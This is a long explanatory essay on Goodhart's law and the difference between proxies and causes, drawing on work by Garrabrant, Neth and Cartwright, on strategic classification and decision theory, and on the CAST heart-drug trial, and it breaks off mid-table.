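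Hacche's main explanation was a reform of 1971. The Bank dropped its ceilings on lending, and the big banks gave up their agreements on interest rates and began to compete for large deposits. Interest-bearing money became more attractive, so people and firms held more of it than the old equations implied. Hacche could better explain the growth of broad money after adding the interest rate on the new deposits to the equations. This is good evidence that a change in the rules altered the relationship, but weaker evidence that targeting the money stock did, because the reform would have changed the banks' behaviour even without a target.

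In an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*, Goodhart calls the sentence "a throwaway line in a speech". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, quotes his reason for it, that past relationships depended on the policy of the time and might not continue if the policy changed. Steele illustrates the law with wedding rings. Ring sales in April correlate with weddings in June and perhaps with births a year or so later. A government that wants fewer births might therefore restrict the sale of rings, but couples would marry and have children without them. Steele says that the law is not about spurious correlations, and he does not count this one as spurious, because weddings connect rings with births. Even so, the example has the same graph as the barometer. The decision to marry (X) leads both to the ring (M) and to the child (G), and no arrow runs from the ring to the child.

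The economist Robert Lucas published a more developed argument in 1976. People base their decisions partly on the policy they expect, so an equation fitted under one policy describes decisions made under that policy. The standard example is the Phillips curve, a past tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation was high. A government might accept more inflation to create jobs, but once workers and firms expected the inflation, they would build it into wages and prices, and the jobs would not last. The policy changes the equations as well as the value of a variable. Steele considers the Lucas critique slightly less pessimistic than Goodhart's law because it includes a remedy, modeling how people would respond to the new policy.

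Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, concerns manipulation. The more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort whatever it was meant to monitor. Campbell's example was school tests, which can be a good guide to achievement when teachers aim at general competence. Once teachers aim for high scores instead, the scores become a worse guide and the teaching suffers too. *Goodhart's law* adds that officials who set a target also want to show that they have met it, so they may overlook manipulation by the people they regulate.

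Garrabrant thought that the original law was mainly about what he called adversarial Goodhart, in which other people manipulate the proxy for their own benefit. That describes Campbell's teachers well, but it fits the British banks less well, because they were competing for customers and had no need to mislead the Bank of England about the money stock. Manheim and Garrabrant are more cautious about the history, noting that nobody had stated these laws formally and that their own categories do not match what the laws originally described.

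### A correlation that is not causal

In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant says causal Goodhart requires a non-causal correlation between the proxy M and the goal G. He describes two graphs that produce such a correlation, M ← G, where the goal causes the proxy, and M ← X → G, where X causes both. He adds that the person must raise the proxy by some means that does not involve the goal. In the second graph, the means must not involve X either. Filling a car's tank moves the needle on the fuel gauge by adding fuel, so it is not a case of causal Goodhart.

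Garrabrant found it hard to think of convincing examples, in AI or elsewhere. People seldom make the mistake in its simplest form, such as eating caviar to become rich. He suggested that some people may avoid the doctor because hearing no bad news about their health correlates with being healthy, but he was not sure that this was their reason. He also thought that people who object to a policy by saying that correlation does not imply causation are usually warning of causal Goodhart.

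His test is to check whether the failure disappears when someone selects a high proxy instead of raising it. This helps with mixed cases, which the definition leaves unclear. In the office where each extra unit of hours adds 0.25 to output, a manager who selects people who stay one unit longer gets 1.25 more output per person on average, but making everybody stay one unit longer adds only 0.25. The difference of 1 is the part of the expected gain lost to causal Goodhart.

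### An action that breaks the relationship

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between a proxy and a goal that results from optimisation. They call the effect causal when an action by the regulator, their name for whoever is optimising, causes the collapse.

Under this definition, the regulator does not have to misunderstand anything. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a model of wind speeds to build windmills. The model may be correct when the first windmill is built, but windmills slow the wind, and enough of them in one area will make the old figures useless.

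The effect takes three forms, depending on which variable the regulator changes. In metric manipulation, the regulator changes the proxy directly, for example by pushing the needle of a fuel gauge. In an intermediary intervention, the regulator changes a variable through which the goal affects the proxy, for example by lifting the float in the tank. In a shared-cause intervention, the regulator changes something that affects both the proxy and the goal. For example, pupils' scores on two tests may correlate partly because some pupils are better at taking tests in general. If a teacher trains the whole class in test-taking, the pupils will differ less in that skill, and the correlation between the two scores will probably fall.

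The class may still do better on both tests, and Manheim and Garrabrant accept that the outcome need not be worse than if the teacher had done nothing. They are concerned that the first score now predicts the second less well, so a teacher who keeps relying on it may waste effort or do harm. Under Garrabrant's earlier definition, the training would not be a failure if the second score was the goal and it went up.

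The two accounts also treat an unnoticed common cause differently. Suppose a manager believes that late hours cause output, when motivation causes both. Garrabrant treated this as the standard setting for causal Goodhart in 2017. Manheim and Garrabrant list an "ignored shared cause" among the non-causal effects, because they are considering a manager who uses the mistaken model only to select people. Hours remain a valid proxy for selection as long as motivation varies. Among equally motivated people, however, hours and output are unrelated, so the manager gains nothing by selecting those who stay late. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to extremal Goodhart, since the old relationship between hours and output no longer holds within that group.

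If the same manager orders everybody to stay late, that is metric manipulation, which is causal under both accounts. The dispute over the ignored shared cause is only about what to call a bad selection, and neither account implies that the order would raise output.

### Losing the correlation and missing the goal

The accounts differ more over what counts as failure. The office model in which late hours have no effect on output shows how far apart a lost correlation and a missed goal can be:

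M = X + noise of variance 1

G = 2X + noise of variance 1

As before, motivation X has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A manager could raise average hours by 3 units in four ways. Two act on hours and two on motivation.

| Action | Average hours (M) | Average output (G) | Correlation of M and G |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Add 3 to everyone's hours | 3 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Set everyone's hours to 3 | 3 | 0 | None, as M no longer varies |
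| Add 3 to everyone's motivation | 3 | 6 | 0.63 |
| Set everyone's motivation to 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

Adding 3 to everyone's hours does not change output. The motivated people still stay longest and produce most, so the correlation between hours and output remains at 0.63. Head office would never discover that the policy had achieved nothing by checking every month that hours still correlated with output.

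Setting everyone's motivation to 3 has the opposite result. Hours become 3 plus noise and output becomes 6 plus noise. The two noise terms are independent, so the correlation between hours and output is 0. The same monthly check would now raise an alarm, although average output has risen by 6 units.

A relationship can also change without any change in the correlation. Before the manager did anything, a person whose hours were 3 units above the old average produced 3 units more than average. After the manager added 3 to everyone's hours, a person at that level produced only the average amount. The fitted line kept its slope but moved down by 3. Hours can still be used to rank the staff, but output forecasts from the old line will be 3 units too high. Whether the relationship has "collapsed" therefore depends on what people use it for.

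Garrabrant's definition is more useful to a manager deciding whether to extend everyone's hours, because it concerns output. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition matters to a manager who has already extended them and wants to know whether hours are still a good basis for promotions.

The correlation can also disappear under selection while the goal keeps improving. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy. They represent optimisation by keeping only the cases where the proxy exceeds a threshold, then raising that threshold without limit. This does not change any case's proxy value, so causal Goodhart cannot arise.

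Majka and El-Mhamdi consider only cases where the proxy exceeds a threshold m. They show that if the goal and the discrepancy both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more, the average goal among these cases eventually rises in proportion to m. The correlation within them falls in proportion to 1/m, so doubling an already high threshold roughly halves the correlation. It falls because cases above a very high threshold have almost the same proxy value, and the small differences between them are a poor guide to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the "benign" form of Goodhart's law. In another example, extreme discrepancies are much more common than under a bell curve and tend to come with a low goal. Raising the threshold then drives the average goal to its minimum. They recommend treating the correlation as a first check and then looking at the goal itself.

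### Parents, siblings and children

Justin Shovelain and Jeremy Gillen classify proxies by their place in the causal graph. A parent proxy is a cause of the goal, a child proxy is an effect of it, and a sibling proxy shares a cause with it. A disconnected proxy has no causal link to the goal, or only a very distant one.

| Proxy | Graph | Example | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | M → G | Money, as a proxy for happiness | Further money adds little, and earning it costs free time |
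| Sibling | M ← X → G | An entrance test, as a proxy for doing a job well | Candidates find out the questions in advance |
| Child | M ← G | A test for common contaminants, as a proxy for clean water | The water contains something the test does not cover |
| Disconnected | No arrows | The number of pirates, as a proxy for world temperature | More pirates would not cool the planet |

The barometer is a sibling proxy, the fuel gauge is a child, and the shopkeeper's red cars are disconnected. The scheme does not cover the surviving restaurants, where plain decor correlated with good food only because the other restaurants had closed.

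The effect of raising a proxy depends on how someone raises it, as well as on the proxy's place in the graph. Teaching candidates the skills that the job requires will improve both their test scores and their work, while leaking the questions will improve only the scores. Shovelain and Gillen therefore draw the variables that the decision-maker controls, which they call action variables, separately from the proxy. Garrabrant's definition also depends on how the proxy is raised, specifically on whether the action affects the proxy through the goal.

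In a later post based on Shovelain's ideas, Mateusz traces every Goodhart problem to a misunderstanding of the causal relationships between the action, the goal and its measurement. The mistake can be about structure (which variables affect which), function (the equations that describe those effects) or randomness (how the noise behaves). Causal Goodhart is a mistake about structure, and extremal Goodhart is one about function. Adversarial Goodhart occurs because the world has changed between learning and acting. Mateusz attributes regressional Goodhart to an action that affects the measurement by a path that doesn't go through the goal. This explanation fits poorly, since a basketball coach who picks a seven-footer suffers from regressional Goodhart without affecting anyone's height.

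The claim appears to contradict Manheim and Garrabrant, who hold that causal Goodhart can occur even when the regulator understands everything. Much of the conflict comes from a third definition of failure. For Mateusz, a Goodhart failure occurs when the goal changes less favourably than expected and the decision-maker can see afterwards that a different action would have been right. A developer who knows that windmills slow the wind, and builds the best number of them, has not failed in this sense. Manheim and Garrabrant would still count the case as a failure because the old wind figures are now useless. If the slower wind surprised the developer, Mateusz would say that the developer's model had left out the windmills. Mateusz argues that, strictly, an intervention cannot break a correct causal diagram, so if one seems to, the diagram is missing something.

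Mateusz's claim is hard to refute largely because it covers so much. A complete causal model includes every equation and the distribution of every noise term, so almost any wrong prediction about an action is a mistake about causes. By that standard, the manager who thinks that late hours raise output and the gardener who waters tomatoes until the roots rot have made the same kind of error. But they need different advice. The gardener should use less water, and the manager should leave the hours alone.

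### When the proxy does cause the goal

The gardener's proxy fails through saturation, meaning that each increase does less good than the one before. Trade-offs often make this worse. Suppose that happiness from money equals the square root of weekly income, and that earning another £300 a week takes away free time worth 8 points of happiness. Going from £100 to £400 adds 10 points from money, for a net gain of 2. Going from £400 to £700 adds only about 6.5, for a net loss of about 1.5, so earning more is no longer worthwhile even though money still causes happiness.

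Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built a general model of such trade-offs in 2020. The philosopher Neth examines it closely in *Against Proxy Optimization*. In the model, a state of the world has several features, such as happiness and beauty. The goal depends on all of these features, while the proxy depends on only some. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point more of one feature means less of another.

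In Neth's example, the goal G is happiness plus beauty, and the proxy M is happiness alone, perhaps because nobody can measure beauty. Neither feature can fall below 0, and the limit on resources is

2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20

The world starts with 3 units of each. The table shows one path to the highest possible happiness.

| Happiness (M) | Beauty | Happiness + beauty (G) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
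| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.2 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first there are resources to spare, and both the proxy and the goal rise. From 3.58 onwards, happiness can increase only if beauty decreases. Each unit of happiness still adds exactly one unit to G, but the goal falls because the intervention that raises happiness also takes resources from beauty, much as the guard at the office door raised hours but lowered motivation.

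This isn't causal Goodhart by Garrabrant's test, because selecting a world gives no better result than intervening in one. Someone who picked a world with 4.2 units of happiness from all the possible worlds, without changing any of them, would find at most 0.70 units of beauty in it.

Neth calls happiness a subset proxy here, because it covers part of what makes up the goal. He contrasts this with a correlated proxy, such as a barometer reading, which depends only on features outside the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem applies to both. If optimisation settles on a state where the proxy is as high as resources allow, every feature that the proxy omits will be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, reducing an omitted feature could still raise the proxy further. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications and ends up sending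 journals variations of the same paper, because the count doesn't measure originality.

Reducing the omitted features to their minimum does not always harm the goal, so the argument needs a further condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose one called Compactness. It requires that, for any level of the goal, the states that reach that level and satisfy the resource limit form a closed and bounded set, so no feature can rise or fall without limit within that set. They prove that under this condition, maximising the proxy can push the goal below any given level, provided that some omitted feature can fall low enough.

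Neth objects that this proviso may not hold. If the world in his example starts with 2 units each of happiness and beauty, maximising happiness raises G from 4 to 4.25, because beauty cannot fall below 0. Compactness is therefore too weak to guarantee harm. It is also too strong, because it excludes any goal with a limit to how bad things can get. Neth shows this by rescaling the total of happiness and beauty to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the states. The best state and the damage from maximising happiness stay the same, but Compactness no longer holds.

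He proposes two conditions instead. Minimal Balance requires at least one omitted feature to be above its minimum whenever the goal is at its highest possible value. Maximising the proxy then misses the best state. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then leaves the world worse than it was. The start with 3 units of each feature satisfies both conditions, since no world without beauty can score more than 4.25. The start with 2 units of each satisfies only Minimal Balance.

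The size of the loss also matters, because measuring the whole goal may take a lot of resources. The best possible state in the example has about 3.32 units of each feature and a G of 6.64. Maximising happiness gives a G of 4.25, so measuring and maximising the goal itself would be worthwhile if doing so used up no more than about 2.4 units of G. Compared with doing nothing, maximising happiness lowers G by 1.75 units from the first starting point and raises it by 0.25 from the second.

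Neth's results apply only to the end state of optimisation, and he acknowledges that they cannot be used to predict when the goal will start to fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy during optimisation so that it always covers the features that currently matter most and least to the goal, while the others stay fixed. Neth points out that this requires measuring how much each feature contributes to the goal, and that people who could do that would have little need for a proxy.

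## When can a proxy that does not cause the goal still be used?

A proxy with no effect on the goal can still show where the goal is already high. The family with the barometer used it this way to choose a day for a picnic, and an employer does the same when hiring by test score. This works as long as scores correlate with ability as they did before, which may change once applicants know what the employer is looking for.

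### Hiring by test score

Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants for 100 jobs and gives them all a written test. The proxy M is the score, the goal G is how well a person would do the job, and the common cause X is aptitude, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The equations are those of the office where late hours had no effect on output:

M = X + noise of variance 1

G = 2X + noise of variance 1

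The employer hires the 100 people with the highest scores. The top tenth of a bell curve averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of M is √2, so the average score of the new staff is 1.755 × √2, or about 2.48. Since the slope of G on M is 1, their average performance is also about 2.48.

Now suppose a tutor coaches all 1,000 applicants in exam technique until they all score 2.48. The employer can no longer tell them apart and hires 100 at random.

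| What happens | Average score of those hired | Average performance of those hired |
|---|---|---|
| The employer hires at random | 0 | 0 |
| The employer hires the top tenth by score | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| The tutor brings everyone's score to 2.48 | 2.48 | 0 |

Half of the variance in the original scores comes from aptitude, so the top-scoring tenth have an average aptitude of 1.24. Each unit of aptitude adds 2 to performance. Coaching leaves applicants' aptitude unchanged, at an average of 0. Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart relies on this difference between selecting cases where the proxy is already high and raising the proxy.

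But selection doesn't make anyone better at the job. The 900 people the employer turns away average −0.28 in performance, so the average for all 1,000 is still 0. That doesn't matter to the employer, but a government that wanted a more capable workforce would gain nothing from hiring by test score, unless it put people into jobs that suited them better.

### When the applicants respond

Even if the employer only selects, the applicants can intervene. When they cram for the test, their scores acquire a new cause that may have nothing to do with aptitude. Let cramming add independent variation with a variance of 2:

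M = X + cramming of variance 2 + noise of variance 1

1. The variance of M is now 4 and its standard deviation is 2, so the top tenth score on average 1.755 × 2, or 3.51, above the mean.
2. Only a quarter of the variance comes from aptitude, so their average aptitude is 3.51 ÷ 4, or about 0.88.
3. Their average performance is twice that, or about 1.75.

The employer still does better than by hiring at random, but loses about 30% of the test's benefit. If cramming had a variance of 6, the employer would lose half.

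An employer who relied on the old records would expect the new staff to perform at 3.51, twice the true figure. Fitting a new line to the new data would correct the forecast, since the slope is now 0.5. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) mentions a general result of this kind by Perdomo and others, who studied predictions that change what they predict. Under certain mathematical conditions, repeatedly refitting a model to fresh data brings it close to the best one available. But even with accurate forecasts, the employer would still have lost the able applicants whose places went to people who crammed.

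The damage comes from differences in cramming. If everybody gained 2 points, the order would stay the same and the employer would hire the same 100 people. A fixed pass mark would work less well. A mark of 1.81 would let through the top tenth of applicants before the cramming but about 55% after it, and the average performance of those who passed would then be only 1.01.

Cramming can even make the test more useful if able people do more of it. If each unit of aptitude led to one more unit of cramming, and cramming did not otherwise vary, the average performance of the top tenth would rise to 3.14. So an employer who wants to know how preparation affects the test has to find out who prepares and why.

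### Gaming and improvement

Preparation can also change the goal. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) describes a software company that screens applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, which are programs that volunteers write and share. Applicants who know this may contribute more. The company then gets better applicants if contributing makes people better engineers (M → G), but only more contributions if the two are correlated because good engineers contribute more (M ← G).

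Miller and colleagues define the improvement from a rule as the average of G after people respond to the rule minus the average of G without it. They say the rule encourages improvement if this difference is positive, and gaming otherwise. By this definition, the cramming above is gaming, because average performance stays at 0.

It might seem that an employer could encourage improvement simply by rewarding only those proxies that cause the goal. Miller and colleagues give a counterexample in which study raises skill and skill raises a test score:

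study (X) → skill (G) → score (M)

The employer rewards only the score, which does not affect skill. But applicants can change both their study and their score, and the cost of changing one may depend on what they do about the other. Say that each point is worth 1 to an applicant, who studies s units more and raises the score by t points at a cost of

½(s² + 2cst + (1 + c²)t²)

If c is negative, extra study makes points easier to gain, as in an exam that is hard to pass without understanding the subject. If c is positive, extra study makes them harder to gain, perhaps because it uses evenings the applicant could spend memorising past papers. The applicant does best with t = 1 and s = −c. Each unit of study adds one unit of skill.

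| c | Best response | Change in skill |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Gain 1 point and study 0.5 more | +0.5 |
| 0 | Gain 1 point and study as before | 0 |
| 0.5 | Gain 1 point and study 0.5 less | −0.5 |

With c = −0.5, gaining a point costs 0.625 without extra study but only 0.5 with it. The employer therefore gets more skilled applicants by rewarding a score that has no effect on skill. To predict this, the employer must know what causes skill and which ways of raising the score cost least.

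Miller and colleagues also prove that nobody can reliably design rules that encourage improvement without solving a problem of causal inference. Imagine a program that takes records of some variables and the costs of changing them, and either returns a rule that improves the goal or reports that no such rule exists. Someone who knew that V and W were directly linked, but not in which direction, could use the program to find out:

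1. Name W as the goal.
2. Make V free to change and everything else too expensive.
3. Run the program. If V causes W, it returns a rule that gets people to change V in a way that raises W. If W causes V, it reports failure, because no change to V will affect W.

One run for each link would show the direction of every arrow in the graph. But observational records don't always determine these directions, as the four office models with identical data showed, so no program could do this from records alone. The proof assumes that people can always raise an effect on average by changing one of its causes. Miller and colleagues note that this assumption can fail, for example when a cause only makes its effect more variable.

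They add that their theorem is not in itself a "hardness" result, since a designer is no worse off than anyone else who needs to learn about causes. A designer who can run experiments can learn the causal directions that can't be determined from records alone.

### Trying out the rules

People respond to a published rule, so each rule is also an experiment. Shavit and colleagues use this to find the rule that leads to the best average outcome without first learning the causal graph. The decision-maker measures the average outcome under a rule that rewards nothing, then under rules that each reward one visible feature. With d features, this takes d + 1 trials, which can run at the same time on different groups of people.

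In an imaginary example, a car insurer wants its customers to drive safely (G). It can see whether they own a car, drive a minivan or have a motorcycle licence, but not how carefully they drive. Minivan drivers tend to be careful, often because they are parents. Buying a new car makes people drive more carefully to protect it. Learning to ride a motorcycle teaches people to anticipate what motorcyclists will do, but it also makes them more willing to take risks. The last column of the table follows from the numbers that Shavit and colleagues assign to these effects.

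| Feature rewarded | Does it cause safety? | How customers respond | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning a car | No | They buy new cars and drive more carefully | +2 |
| Driving a minivan | No | They become no safer | 0 |
| Motorcycle licence | Yes, +1 | They learn to ride and become more reckless | 1 − 2 = −1 |

The insurer should therefore reward car ownership, which does not itself make anybody safer, rather than the licence, which does. Minivan ownership is useless as an incentive, but it still helps the insurer set prices because careful drivers are more likely to own minivans. The insurer can use it as long as few people buy a minivan just for the discount.

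Effects add up in the model, so the insurer can calculate the best rule from these trials. It weights each feature by how much rewarding it changes safety, here 2, 0 and −1, and scales the weights to fit its limit on their total size. The motorcycle licence has the negative weight, so customers with one would pay more. A rule based on the true causal effects of the visible features would instead reward the licence, which would make customers less safe.

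The method depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that people respond in the way that benefits them most, that the burden on them rises with the square of their effort, and that new people arrive for each trial. Shavit and colleagues also warn that the trial rules predict badly while they are in use, and that the method works better for outcomes that appear quickly, such as short-term creditworthiness, than for long careers.

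Other researchers also learn from how people respond. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) uses strategic behaviour to discover which features affect an outcome. *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (2021) estimates the size of those effects from people's responses, then calculates the rule that would improve outcomes most. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) points out that all such work must make assumptions about the causal structure.

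### Cartwright's insurance policy

The difference between a sign and a cause also matters when people choose their own actions. *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (Cartwright, 1979) begins with a letter from TIAA, a company that sold life insurance to college teachers. TIAA told Cartwright that its customers lived longer on average than those of ordinary commercial insurers, but that buying a policy would not make her live longer.

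An insurer could use the policy as a sign of long life, but Cartwright could not use it to live longer. She argues that this difference does not depend on anyone's theories or wishes. In her other example, spraying oil on swamps helps stop malaria from spreading, but burying contaminated blankets does not.

Decision theorists often judged a strategy by whether the goal was more probable among people who followed it. With M for holding a policy and G for a long life, the test is

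P(G | M) > P(G)

Made-up numbers show why this fails. Suppose the policy has no effect on how long people live, but 90% of policyholders are in good health, compared with half the population. Suppose also that 60% of healthy people live to 85, compared with 20% of the rest. Then 56% of policyholders live to 85 (0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20%), compared with 40% of the population, so the policy passes the test.

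Cartwright's solution is to compare people who are alike in every other cause of the goal, then average the results using each group's share of the population:

Σ P(G | M, X = x) P(X = x) > Σ P(G | X = x) P(X = x)

Σ means summing over the values of X, which here is health. Healthy people have a 60% chance of reaching 85 with or without a policy, and the others have a 20% chance. Both sides come to 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20%, or 40%, and the policy fails. We calculated the chance of sun the same way when somebody fixed the barometer's needle.

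The method works only if X contains the right variables, and Cartwright bases her main argument on this. The graduate school at Berkeley was once accused of discrimination because it admitted a smaller share of women than of men. When researchers compared applicants department by department, they found that most departments admitted women at about the same rate as men or a higher one. Women had been more likely than men to apply to departments that rejected most applicants.

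That counts as a defence because the choice of department affects an applicant's chances. If the gap had disappeared when the researchers grouped applicants by how well they could roller-skate, nobody would have accepted that as a defence. A third variable with the right correlations can reverse any association, so we need to know which variables cause the goal before we can choose the groups. Cartwright concludes that correlations alone cannot separate effective strategies from ineffective ones, and that causal laws are therefore indispensable.

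Thirty years later, Cartwright (2009), in *How To Do Things With Causes*, called this argument "badly flawed", although she still accepted its conclusion. Her formula holds everything else fixed, which real policies seldom do. When California quickly cut class sizes across the state, it needed far more teachers and classrooms. In her account, poor teaching and facilities offset the benefit of smaller classes, and reading scores did not rise as hoped. On her revised view, causal knowledge is not enough to choose a strategy, but buying TIAA's policy still does not make people live longer.

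### The smoking lesion

Decision theorists argue about a harder version of the insurance example, usually called the smoking lesion. Stern, in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, calls it "Big Tobacco's Dream". In an imaginary world, a genetic condition, the lesion, makes people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. Smoking and cancer therefore correlate, but smoking does not cause cancer. Someone who would enjoy smoking but wants to avoid cancer is deciding whether to start.

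Suppose that 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the lesion, and that 30% of people with it and 5% of people without it get cancer. Then 25% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers get cancer. Let the pleasure of smoking be worth 1 and getting cancer be worth −100.

Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected value given that the person takes it. This value is 1 − 0.25 × 100 = −24 for smoking and −0.10 × 100 = −10 for abstaining, so the theory recommends abstaining.

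The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that the theory evaluates an action by what it would cause, rather than by what it is evidence for. A person who thinks there is an even chance that they have the lesion has a 17.5% chance of cancer whether or not they smoke. Smoking is then worth −16.5 and abstaining −17.5. Smoking would be worth 1 more than abstaining whatever the person's estimate of the chance of having the lesion, so the theory recommends smoking.

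Causal decision theorists accuse their opponents of treating a symptom as if changing it would change its cause. They argue that the abstainer gives up a pleasure for evidence of not having the lesion, but abstaining doesn't affect whether they have it, just as moving a barometer's needle to "fair" doesn't improve the weather.

Evidential decision theorists can reply that their principle is hard to reject. Stern quotes Papineau's remark in its favour: "Doesn't everybody want it to be probable that they will get what they want?" Evidential decision theorists can also deny that their theory recommends abstaining. The "tickle defence", which the philosophers Ellery Eells and Huw Price developed in the 1980s, holds that the lesion has to influence the choice through something like a craving, which the person can feel before deciding. Suppose 80% of people with the craving have the lesion, whether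 or not they smoke. Somebody who notices the craving already has a 25% chance of cancer, and smoking does not change that estimate. Evidential decision theory then gives −24 for smoking and −25 for abstaining, so it recommends smoking too.

This works only if the person can observe everything that links the lesion to the choice. If the lesion also weakened people's resistance to cravings, giving in would be further evidence of the lesion. Stern's *The Chances of Choices* raises the same difficulty for Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. A person can take only a closed box, or both it and a clear box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the person to take only that box, and nothing if she expected them to take both. If she foresees both people's inclinations and whether they will follow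 them, knowing one's own inclination does not remove the correlation between the choice and the money in the closed box.

Newcomb's problem also makes the evidential side look stronger. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average, while people who take both get $11,000. Causal decision theorists answer that the money was in place before anyone chose, so taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains.

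### Is a decision an intervention?

Glymour and Meek proposed in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that the two camps disagree less about rationality than about what happens when somebody decides. Both can use the evidential formula, but they get different answers because one conditions on the act and the other on an intervention that brings it about. As Stern describes the proposal in *Decision and Intervention* (2019), a person who follows the formula will smoke if they see themselves as intervening and abstain if they don't.

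To represent an intervention, Stern adds a variable I to the graph of the lesion:

I → smoking ← lesion → cancer

The arrows from I and the lesion meet at smoking, a collider, so I and the lesion are independent. An intervention to smoke is therefore no evidence of cancer, even though smoking is. If the lesion influences a person's decision to smoke as it influences everyone else's, that decision is not an intervention, and it is evidence of cancer. Similarly, the experimenter who set the barometer's dial to match the air pressure was not intervening in this sense, because the pressure influenced the setting.

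This explains why both answers can seem sensible, but Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, doubts that people can always intervene in the required sense. Perhaps a person's character completely determines the choice, and the predictor makes mistakes only because she cannot see all of it. The person then cannot act independently of their character, but still has to choose. Robots also have to make decisions, and few people think they have free will of that kind. If random muscle twitches sometimes produced the act, they would count as interventions in the technical sense, but nobody controls them.

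Stern discusses one possible reply, that standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices, which must be independent of the other causes in the graph. A person facing Newcomb's predictor may doubt that their choice is genuine, but should still choose as if it were.

An intervention can also be misleading evidence when a person is unsure of the probabilities. In Schwarz's example, the person gives equal credence to two hypotheses. Under the first, the chance of intervening to smoke and the chance of cancer are both 90%. Under the second, both are 10%. The two events are independent under each hypothesis. But someone who intervenes to smoke should become 90% confident in the first hypothesis, which raises their estimate of the chance of cancer from 50% to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. They would then have a reason to abstain, even though they are certain that smoking doesn't cause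 cancer.

Stern's solution in *The Chances of Choices* is to require that all options have equal chances just before a genuine choice. If the chance of intervening to smoke were 50% under both hypotheses, intervening to smoke would be evidence for neither, and the estimate would stay at 50%. He finds this view of choice attractive but does not claim to have shown that it is true.

Schwarz prefers to calculate the value of each option under each hypothesis and average the results, weighted by the person's credences before choosing. The estimate is again 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10%, or 50%, for both options. This is essentially the causal decision theory that David Lewis and Brian Skyrms had already developed, and it does not need the idea of an intervention. Cartwright had noted in 1979 that her formula for effective strategies has the same structure as Skyrms's. In the smoking lesion case, Schwarz's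 preferred method treats having the lesion and not having it as the two hypotheses, and smoking comes out better by 1 under each.

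## What has happened when policies raised such a proxy?

In the smoking lesion problem, it is given that smoking does not cause cancer, but doctors and school officials usually know only that a proxy correlates with their goal. In four well-known cases, many of them assumed the proxy was a cause of the goal and tried to change it. Researchers later compared people who had the treatment with similar people who did not, which nobody could do for the Bank of England's monetary targets.

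A policy may disappoint because raising the proxy does not raise the goal (causal Goodhart), because it did harm in another way, or because it was sound but people carried it out badly. A trial of the policy does not by itself show which of these happened.

### Drugs for irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, many patients have extra, early heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. *Which postinfarction ventricular arrhythmias should be treated?* (Bigger, Weld and Rolnitzky, 1982) followed 430 survivors for at least a year. The 26% who had ten or more extra beats an hour were 2.6 times as likely to die within the year as the rest. The proxy M is the number of extra beats, which doctors wanted to lower, and the goal G is survival.

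Patients with many extra beats also tended to have weak hearts, an obvious common cause of both the extra beats and death. But Bigger and colleagues found that the extra beats still predicted death after adjusting for other risk factors. Two years later, Bigger's *Do ventricular arrhythmias and left ventricular dysfunction predict mortality* reported a similar result in 766 patients. After adjustment for how well the heart pumped, patients with three or more extra beats an hour died at about twice the rate of those with fewer than one.

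The case for treatment seemed strong. Many sudden deaths after a heart attack come from ventricular fibrillation, in which the lower chambers quiver instead of pumping, and an extra beat can set it off. Drugs could control about 90% of the frequent or repeated extra beats. No definitive trial had shown that controlling them saved lives, and *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) cites a series of earlier studies that had found no long-term benefit. Doctors often prescribed the drugs anyway. By April 1989, more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide for various heart rhythm problems, according to manufacturers' estimates in Maloney's editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989).

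The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began enrolling patients in June 1987. *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators' first account, describes a two-stage design. The investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. In 1,727 of them, or 75%, a drug suppressed the extra beats. The main trial included only these patients and randomly assigned them to continue the drug or receive a placebo. So if the treatment failed, it would do so even though the drug could suppress the extra beats, which were the proxy.

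On 11 April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the results so far. Of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, 56 had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs later that month. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo had died after an average of ten months (Journal Watch, 1991).

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
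|---|---|---|
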